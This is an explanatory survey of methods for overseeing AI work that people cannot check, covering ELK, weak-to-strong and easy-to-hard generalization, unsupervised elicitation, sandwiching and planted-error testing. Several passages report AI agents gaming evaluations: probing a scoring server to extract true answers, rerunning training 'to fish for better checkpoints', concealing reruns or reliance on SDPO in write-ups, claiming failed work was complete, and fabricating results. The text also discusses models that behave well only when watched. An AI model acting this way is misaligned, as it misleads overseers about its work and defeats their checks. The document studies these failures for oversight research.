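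They also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that two models share some errors. The overseer gives both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. If this happens on 6 of 100 pairs, the models share at least 6 errors. They may share more, because on other pairs both models might accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the overseer can't tell them apart from correct ones.

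Gorbett and colleagues measured how much this method misses, using the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers, adjusted because the models said yes too often. On three of the sets of claims, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, but the minimum that contradictions could prove was only 2% to 11%. They also proved that no other method can guarantee a higher minimum from the same verdicts without assumptions about which claims are true. Training a model to avoid contradictions could bring their number close to zero without making the model any more accurate, which would make the minimum even less useful.

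## Training on tasks that can be checked and relying on the rest

Developers want models to do good work even where nobody can judge it, but RLHF can't be relied on to teach this, because it rewards errors that the judges miss. Some researchers therefore propose giving feedback only on tasks where it is reliable, in the hope that the model's good performance carries over to the rest.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to say whether two drugs are safe together. Pharmacists grade its answers on 5,000 well-studied pairs and never make a mistake. Patients then ask about pairs that nobody has studied. If the chatbot learned to work out how drugs behave in the body, it may still be right about those pairs. But it might instead have learned to predict what a pharmacist would conclude, which gives the same answers on all 5,000 pairs and could be wrong on the new ones.

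### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this difficulty with a thought experiment. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for plans whose predicted footage they would approve.

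Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor's calculations must account for the tampering, even though it isn't visible in the footage. Getting a model to report information like this is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's calculations. People train it on situations they fully understand, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. But this training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports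 whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A robber carries it out in view of the camera | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Someone steals it and the camera still shows it in place | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

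People can label only the first two situations reliably, and there the reporters agree. In terms of probability,

odds of a translator after training = odds before × (chance of these labels from a translator ÷ chance of these labels from a simulator).

The two chances are equal, so correctly labelled examples don't change the odds, whether there are ten or ten million. Mistakes in the labels make the odds worse, because training then favours the simulator. If the footage fools people into mislabelling 50 of 10,000 examples, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches only 9,950.

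Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the translator anyway, since the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. But the simulator could be simpler if the predictor's way of representing the world is very different from ours. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model that gives whatever answer people are likely to believe will say yes, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates.

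More cameras would make tampering harder, but a capable enough system might find plans that fool all of them. Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a simulator's answers depend only on what people can see. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could use the predictor's calculations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the footage, so its answers would vary regardless of which situation was real.

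Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. A counterexample doesn't show how often the proposal would fail in practice, so an overseer would need experiments to find that out.

### Easy-to-hard generalization

In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a model on problems that people can grade and then use it on harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They gave models solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 but only the questions from levels 4 and 5.

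One model, the generator, learned to write solutions, and another, the evaluator, learned from easy problems to score each step and the final answer. The generator then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores decided the answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and two give the answer 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. A simple majority vote would choose 12, but the weighted vote chooses 15, by 1.7 to 0.4.

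With this kind of selection from 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator got 52.5% of the 500 test problems right. With a simple majority vote among 256 solutions, generators of the same size, also trained on easy problems, got 43% or 46%, depending on the training data. Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way got 34.0% of the problems right with a single attempt at each, slightly more than the 31.4% for a model of that size trained on example solutions at all five difficulty levels.

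Judging may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than solving does, because a hard problem often consists of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order. An evaluator that can spot an algebra mistake in a solution to a level 2 problem can spot the same mistake in a solution to a level 5 problem. It would have more trouble if the hard problem needed an idea that never appears in the easy ones.

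These scores are very low by today's standards, but the experiment's design is still useful. Its main weakness as a guide to tasks that people cannot check is that level 5 is not much harder than level 3, and the models had probably read harder mathematics before the experiment began. Sun and colleagues could also confirm that the method worked because they had the answers to the hard problems, while someone without the answers would have to assume that it did.

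### Weak-to-strong generalization

People's feedback on hard tasks may be faulty without being useless. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model could learn from a weaker teacher's labels and end up better than the teacher. In their experiments, a small AI model took the place of the human teacher:

1. Train the small model on true labels, then have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
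2. Train the strong model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the strong model trained on true labels scores 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A quarter of the answers are still wrong in this example, so a high PGR doesn't mean that the answers are reliable. The measure is also unstable when the gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on true labels is small. If the weak model scored 78% instead of 60%, a change of one percentage point in the accuracy of the strong model trained on its labels would change the PGR by 50 points.

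Burns and colleagues used models related to GPT-4, some of them no more capable than GPT-2, a much older model.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often about half for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest teacher | Rewarding confidence raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the models were closer in size | Training models of intermediate size along the way |
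| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Intermediate models did not help |

Rewarding confidence means adding a term to the training objective that favours the strong model's own confident predictions, even when they conflict with the teacher's labels. This worked well on language questions, where the strong model's predictions were often better than those labels. The poor result on preferences is more worrying for oversight because RLHF depends on predicting preferences.

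A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's errors are hard to learn. Suppose a teacher mislabels 40% of claims at random. The true label is still more common for every kind of claim, so a student that learns the general pattern could be right nearly every time. If the teacher instead accepts any claim that includes a statistic, the student can learn that rule and make the same mistakes. Human errors often follow a pattern like this, as with the evaluator who believed a model's invented statistics.

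The strong student models copied some of their teachers' errors. On the preference task, students with much weaker teachers often improved at first and then got worse. Stopping each student at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 points on this task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that point required the true labels.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may have been too easy. First, the strong models may not have learned beforehand what errors small models make, whereas a future model will probably have learned a great deal about human judgement and could imitate it, like the human simulator. Second, the strong models were trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, and there may be no such text for a task that no person can do.

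### Nine agents and a PGR of 97%

The strongest result on this problem came from AI agents that did the research themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on nine agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that looked for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter one. On a chat preference task, two of the human researchers reached a PGR of 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

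One method they found recovered 78% of the gap by estimating when the teacher was likely to be wrong. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A in a type of comparison where it is right 60% of the time, while the strong model gives reply B an 80% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the weight for A is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and the weight for B is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The chance that B is better is 0.32/(0.12 + 0.32), or 73%, and the student learns from that figure instead of the teacher's label. The method then uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and trains again.

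The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, but another method Wen and colleagues tried worked only on mathematics. When they applied the 78% method to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they drew out the model's own opinions poorly, because they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B.

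The 97% figure is also less relevant to an overseer without a reference standard than it seems. The methods trained the student only on weak labels, but the agents chose among methods by submitting predictions, as often as they liked, to a server that scored them against the true answers. They extracted some of those answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. On coding tasks, they bypassed the weak teacher by running the programs to find out which were correct. Nobody can run such a server for tasks that people can't check, so the overseer would have to choose a method on checkable tasks and hope that it was also the best one for the rest.

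### Unsupervised elicitation

If people's labels are bad enough, it may be better not to use them. Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out what a model has already learned by searching for a set of answers that fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a version called Internal Coherence Maximization. It labels claims as true or false as follows:

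1. Give about eight randomly chosen claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim, show the model all the claims labelled so far, and use the label that the model considers most likely.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, replace them with the consistent pair that gives the best overall score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
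5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then train the model on the finished labels.

The score is

*U* = *αP* − *I*,

where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and *α* sets how much weight predictability gets. *P* is a sum of logarithms of probabilities. If the model gives each of ten labels a 90% chance, *P* is about −1.1, and if it gives each a 60% chance, *P* is about −5.1. The penalty for contradictions is there because labelling every claim "true" would make the labels very easy to predict.

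The search sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it escape from a set of wrong answers that support each other. With the paper's settings, it accepts a 2-point drop 82% of the time at the start and about 18% of the time after 2,000 steps.

| Task | Trained on outside labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% |
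| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (labels from people) | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% (true labels) | 79.7% |

The blog task, identifying a blogger's gender, comes closest to work that people cannot check, because five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time. The model did much better without any labels from them. The researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

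Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. Another reward model assigned these scores, so higher scores do not necessarily mean more correct answers.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why methods like this can work. A large model can fit a few labels in many ways, and most of those ways will fail on new questions. Looking for coherence favours the answers that the original model can describe most simply. That model is the best guide available because it learned from the largest sample of text. But answers based on a misconception that runs through that text would also be coherent.

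The search can find only concepts that the model already has and treats as relevant. As a test, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered. People therefore still have to say what they want and check that the model has understood it.

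### Stress tests with more realistic data

The standard test sets may make these methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built data sets with three problems they expect in real use: features that stand out more than the truth, very uneven numbers of good and bad examples, and questions with no definite answer. They tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, mostly probes of the model's internal activity, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The easy-to-hard probe learned from simple comparisons of numbers.

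The researchers tested whether the methods could pick up on something other than truth. They gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one solution. The endorsed solution was chosen at random, so the endorsement carried no information about which was correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation, and less than 2 when they changed the tense. The professor's opinion presumably did more harm because it is a plausible answer to "which one is right?"

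The problem also arose without any added sentence. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, every method except a group of probes whose votes were combined sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing or right-wing than by accuracy. On comments from news sites, most methods responded to toxicity at least as much as to sexual explicitness, even when asked about explicitness. An overseer who couldn't judge the statements would see two distinct groups and might mistake them for true and false statements.

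The tests of uneven data used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. The score was the chance that a method would rank a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. It had an advantage because it was trained on number comparisons and never used the uneven data. According to Canavan and colleagues, the unsupervised methods were already weak when half of the sequences were malicious, partly because features such as length interfered.

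Uneven training data can make some probes less accurate. These probes compare the model's activity when "yes" follows a claim with its activity when "no" follows, after subtracting the average for each word. If every claim in the training data is true, "yes" is always right, so the subtraction can also remove the difference between right and wrong. As expected, two kinds of probe did much worse on maths solutions when all the training examples were correct. Surprisingly, they did as well as usual, or better, when all the examples were incorrect.

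For questions with no definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores ÷ variance of all the scores,

with equal weight on maths and politics. If a method gives both kinds of claim the same range of scores, this is 50%, and a good method should come close to 100%. Every method without true labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that were good at the maths. One ended up labelling all the liberal opinions correct.

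The researchers hoped to fix these problems either by combining many probes, in case some had found the truth, or by using unsupervised methods to find candidate concepts and easy labelled examples to choose among them. Both approaches helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. For example, the group of probes that avoided the political distraction was no better than the rest on the news comments.

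These tests leave out some strong candidates, including weak-to-strong methods and anything that further trains the model. Canavan and colleagues replaced Internal Coherence Maximization with a substitute that needs less computation and that other work had found similarly accurate. The models were small and had to answer without reasoning first, so the professor's suggestion might affect newer models less. But the tests show that good results on tidy data are weak evidence of how well a method will work on untidy data. If a company used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, the method's failures could go unnoticed too.

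### The dispute over open-ended work

These methods mostly choose between fixed answers, but much of the work people would like to delegate is open-ended. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run.

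*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, giving each the central question of a different unpublished AI paper. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as if for a major conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

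The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial data sets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times and never got a recommendation to accept. The AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the human reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

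In Sun and colleagues' experiment, judging work carried over better than doing it. The AI reviewers' rejection of two bad papers doesn't show that the same is true of open-ended research, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too. Testing whether these reviewers can judge research would also require giving them good papers.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may also have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, though the unused budget suggests that time wasn't the agents' main problem. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

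Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes tests of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. It also describes earlier research in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared after experts carried out the ideas.

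Anthropic had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery, using safety benchmarks to score their progress. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. It also made models safer in a separate test that uses long conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results are evidence that improvement on one measure can carry over to another. But Anthropic acknowledges that it did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training, and that the conversation test is itself only a proxy for how models behave in the real world.

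The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose a model's score on checkable tasks rises from 40 to 90 while its score on open-ended tasks rises from 10 to 30. The gap doubles from 30 points to 60, even though the open-ended score triples. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the gap even if a good deal of skill carries over. AI systems' recent mathematical discoveries don't settle the disagreement, because a proof checker can provide feedback on hard problems as well as easy ones.

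Even if skill carried over completely, that wouldn't solve the problem Christiano and colleagues described. A model could become an excellent researcher and still write whatever its reviewers would approve, and better research skills might help it do so. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad enough for experts to reject, so they can't show what happens when a model makes mistakes that experts would miss.

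A single round of tests also can't show whether the gap is growing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the new agents do much better on benchmarks but get the same reviews, that will be much stronger evidence that the gap is growing.

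## Testing an oversight method where the answers are known but withheld

Before relying on a method for overseeing work they can't check, people can test it on work that someone else can check. The overseers don't see the correct answers, just as they won't in actual use. Someone who has the answers then counts the errors the overseers missed.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment of this kind called sandwiching. The name refers to the AI model's ability, which lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman and colleagues describe three roles:

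- The non-experts understand what the task is but lack some of the knowledge or skill it needs. They try to get reliable work out of the model.
- The model has most of the knowledge it needs, but often does the task badly if someone simply asks.
- The experts could oversee the work properly. They take no part until the non-experts have finished.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has read far more medical research than any doctor, along with a lot of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical textbook. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only the answers that the model gives every time, with consistent reasons. Doctors then judge the advice. Textbooks are excluded because they are a form of expert help,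 which won't be available for work that no expert can do.

The experiment has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts repeatedly examine the model's output and adjust their approach until they are convinced that the model is doing the task well. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If the model gives bad advice even when doctors supervise it, it may lack the necessary knowledge, in which case better oversight wouldn't help. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether methods of this type are good enough and, if not, how often they fail and how much harm the failures could do.

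The non-experts must decide for themselves when to stop. If the doctors told them after each attempt whether to continue, they would stop at the right moment even if their own judgement was poor. They will have no such feedback when they oversee work that no one can check, so the aim is a method that non-experts can get right on the first attempt. Bowman and colleagues' experiment was easier than this. Participants saw the correct answer after each question and could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the experiment used an answer key in place of experts.

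The researchers who run the outer loop can also mislead themselves. Suppose they try ten methods, each on its own set of 40 errors, and every method catches 30% of errors on average. By luck, the best of the ten will catch about 16 of its 40 errors and look like a 40% method. The researchers need to test the winner again on new errors before they trust its score.

### A test for an ordinary organisation

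Most organisations can't run a research programme, but they can run a smaller version of this experiment. Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to translate its patient leaflets into Somali, which none of its staff can read. The staff check each translation by having a second AI system translate it back into English and comparing the result with the original. To find out how well this check works, the clinic needs a professional translator for a few days.

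1. The clinic chooses 200 paragraphs like the ones it will need to translate in future. Appointment letters would be a poor choice if it plans to translate instructions for taking medicines.
2. The AI system translates them, and the translator corrects its mistakes. The translator then plants one error in each of 40 randomly chosen paragraphs and keeps the list secret. One error might change "twice a day" to "every two days", and another might leave out the word "not".
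3. The staff check all 200 paragraphs as they normally would, ideally mixed in with their other work. They accept or flag each one and say what they think is wrong with those they flag. They stop when they are satisfied, and write down what share of the errors they think they have caught.
4. The translator compares their verdicts with the list. A flag counts as a detection only if the staff identified the planted error.
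5. If the clinic changes its method, it repeats the test with new paragraphs.

Suppose the staff catch 12 of the 40 errors, a detection rate of 30%. If they caught *x* errors out of *n*, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the range of detection rates that fit the result:

95% interval = (*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

For 12 out of 40, this is (13.92 ± 6.00) ÷ 43.84, or about 18% to 45%. At the low end, the staff miss more than four errors for each one they catch, and at the high end slightly more than one. With 48 caught out of 160 planted errors, the range would be 23% to 38%, so quadrupling the number of planted errors roughly halves the uncertainty.

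The clinic may not need to be that precise. If it wants a method that catches at least 90% of errors, catching 12 out of 40 is enough to reject this one. Approving a method takes more evidence. Even if the staff had caught all 40 errors, the clinic could conclude only that the detection rate was probably above 91%.

The staff also flag 8 of the 160 correct paragraphs, a false alarm rate of 5%, with a range of about 3% to 10%. The clinic needs this rate as well as the detection rate, because someone who flagged every paragraph would catch all 40 errors. With both rates, it can use the earlier formula to estimate the error rate in its real leaflets from the share of paragraphs the staff flag.

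The staff's own estimate of the share of errors they caught is also useful. If they estimate 90% and the true figure is 30%, they can't tell when to stop checking.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). It was testing the models rather than the people who check them. The best two models scored 65% on average. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November follow-up in which none of six models, including the two that led the group's general index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard. A high rank on a general index is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the organisation's own tasks.

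### Why planted errors may be easier to catch

The clinic wants to know how many of the AI system's real errors its staff catch, but the planted errors came from a human translator. If the AI system confuses the Somali words for two organs and the second system does too, the second system will turn the wrong Somali word back into the right English one, and the staff will see a perfect match. They are much more likely to notice a planted "every two days", because both systems can translate those words correctly.

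An error inserted into finished work may also contradict the rest of it. If the translator changes the dose in one sentence, the next sentence may still give the correct daily total. A system that misunderstood the dose would probably get both sentences wrong in the same way. People can plant only the errors they think of, so a test is likely to leave out the kinds nobody expects.

An estimate based on planted errors can be badly wrong if the staff catch planted and real errors at different rates. Suppose they catch 30% of planted errors but only 10% of real ones, and over a year they catch 6 real errors. Dividing 6 by 30% gives an estimate of 20 real errors in the leaflets, when there were probably about 60.

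The conditions of the test can also bias its result. One in five of the clinic's test paragraphs contains an error, and staff who keep finding errors may look harder than they would at leaflets that are nearly always right. The test would then overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. It could also understate this, because a translator who tries to be subtle may plant errors that are harder to spot than the system's usual ones. Whoever chooses the errors therefore has a large influence on the result, as in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

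The best remedy is to include real errors. The translator finds some while correcting the AI system's work and could leave a few in place, so that the clinic can compare the detection rates for real and planted errors. But if only 2% of paragraphs contain a real error, the translator would have to read about 2,000 paragraphs to collect 40. Planting errors takes much less work, so it makes sense to plant most of them and use the real ones to see how far off the detection rate for planted errors is. Patients' complaints are another source of real errors, but they leave out any that nobody noticed.

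### Asking models to match an unseen training method

Developers can also withhold a known research result and see whether an AI system can match it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI, which asked AI models to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. A recent paper had already introduced a successful method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

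On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar amounts of time and counted only improvements the rules allowed, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

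Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved partway through training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or that other people had invented them.

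An overseer who had read only the write-ups would probably have concluded that both models had found something new and useful. The researchers could see that the models had fallen far short because they knew from the withheld paper how much improvement was possible. To discover that the reported scores were inflated, they had to read the transcripts and check the training runs, which an overseer with enough expertise and time could do without an answer key.

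### Asking the original authors to grade the answer

Kirgis and colleagues use the term "shadow evaluation" for the study described earlier, in which the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected AI agents' answers to the same questions. The reference standard is the researchers' judgment rather than the answers in their papers, because an agent could have reached a good result by a different route.

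Anonymous conference reviewers usually judge research, but they are not very consistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Someone who sends a conference many AI-written papers can also report only the acceptances. The original authors have spent months on the question, so they are more likely than reviewers to notice a bad argument. Viet Nguyen, for example, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed.

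The study also gives some evidence about AI reviewers as overseers. The agent's own AI reviewer had made much the same objection as Nguyen. But the AI reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. The agents' own reviewers mostly returned a "Weak Reject", which was milder than the authors' verdicts. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, which would have badly misled an overseer who relied on it alone. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports.

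Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in their final papers. Helper agents made up or misreported results on five occasions, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. These errors arose naturally, so there may be others that the researchers don't know about.

Before the test, 12 of the study's co-authors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "Weak Accept". Their median estimate was 30%. Writing down predictions makes it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious, which matters here because, as the paper acknowledges, some of the lead researchers were already known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to start improving themselves soon in a way that leads to runaway superintelligence. The researchers have published the grades and other material so that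 people with different views can check their interpretation.

### Errors in the answer key

All of these tests assume that the withheld answers are right. Amazon tested this assumption in *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* by asking specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. It hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Working unassisted, the specialists were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims. Checking one claim could mean reading several long documents and combining information from them. If these specialists had supplied the withheld answers in a sandwiching experiment, about four in ten of those answers would have been wrong.

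A much smaller error rate in the key can still distort the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the key mislabels 5% of all answers at random. It marks 5 of the wrong answers as correct and 45 of the correct answers as wrong, so it lists 140 answers as wrong. A perfect overseer would flag 95 of those 140 and appear to detect only 68% of the wrong answers. An overseer who makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key will look better than they are.

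Amazon's remedy is called audit-then-score. When an AI fact-checker disagrees with the answer key, it must give its evidence and reasons. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares these with the reasons behind the existing answer and changes the key if the fact-checker has the better case. The fact-checker is scored only after this audit. Over four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%, probably because comparing two explained answers is easier than finding the evidence from scratch.

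A persuasive fact-checker could gradually change the answer key to match its own opinions, including the wrong ones. The hidden claims offer some protection, because Amazon already knew their answers and could see that the changes were mostly improvements. But Amazon could hide only claims it already had answers for, and these may have been easier to settle than the others.

Widely used test sets have similar problems. About 6% of the labels in one part of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are wrong or ambiguous, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reviewed eight more AI tests. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and didn't have enough information about the other four.

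Epoch AI also found errors in FrontierMath, its own set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the models' scores rose after the corrections but their ranking stayed broadly similar. A flawed answer key may therefore still be good enough to choose the better of two oversight methods, even if it gives the wrong missed-error rate for both.

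### Answers that the model has already seen

A test is also misleading if the answers were in the AI system's training data. New models came out while Epoch AI was finishing its study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the study with a method based partly on SDPO. It didn't say so in its write-up, but it had searched the code it was given for the term "SDPO". Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that Astra was much better at inventing training methods, when it had mostly remembered one. (Even the models that knew about SDPO did worse than the original paper.)

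The clinic could make the same mistake by testing its system on a public health leaflet that already has an official Somali translation online. The system might reproduce that translation from memory and then do much worse on the clinic's own leaflets. Leaked answers can also make the checking look better than it is, because an AI assistant that has memorized the right answer can point out an error it would otherwise miss. Unpublished material is the safest choice. If the clinic must use public material, it can compare the results with those from a few newly written paragraphs.

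### From work that experts can judge to work that nobody can

The test gives the clinic direct evidence because Somali translators can judge its leaflets, even if the clinic can't afford to have them read every one. The evidence is much less direct when an AI system does work that no expert can judge.

Cotra argues that methods developed through sandwiching have a good chance of continuing to work once models surpass the best experts. If a method lets non-experts match experts in several subjects, and works for people with very different amounts of knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail as soon as a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. The non-experts must not have used any expert help, or the method might depend on something that later overseers won't have. Cotra also sees value in the practice itself, because researchers would encounter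 problems while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and there is still time to study those problems.

The clinic could run a small version of this comparison by testing staff who speak no Somali and staff who have taken classes for a year. If both groups catch about 70% of the errors, the method doesn't seem to depend much on what the overseer knows. If those who speak no Somali catch 30% and those who have taken classes catch 70%, it would be unwise to expect the method to work when the gap in knowledge is even larger.

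Critics reply that the most likely failure is work that looks good to people without being good, and that human feedback can't show whether a project has avoided this. If people judge both the work and whether the oversight succeeded, they can make the same mistake twice. One critic compares the problem to that of a business owner who relies on a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but can't tell whether the contract provides it, and after centuries of practice there is still no good general solution.

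Cotra agrees that this is a major problem, but thinks the most impressive results will come from methods that go beyond human feedback. Sandwiching partly addresses the problem, because the experts who score the result know more than the non-experts who oversaw it and can catch work that fooled them. The experts can't catch work that would fool everyone, so the critics seem right that success in a sandwiching experiment can't show that a method will work on tasks beyond all experts. Failure is more informative, since a method that doesn't work when the model is weaker than the experts is unlikely to work when the model is stronger.

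Repeated testing makes a method's success weaker evidence that it works. If researchers keep adjusting a method until the experts stop finding errors, they may end up with one whose errors the experts can't see. Researchers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and keeping some experts for a single final test.

A model might also behave well only while it believes people can catch it. Cotra accepts that sandwiching doesn't address this directly, but expects milder versions of the behaviour to appear first, when researchers could still study them. Overseers can't count on keeping a test secret from the model. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding one from a capable model is becoming infeasible.

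## Deciding what to delegate and how far to rely on it

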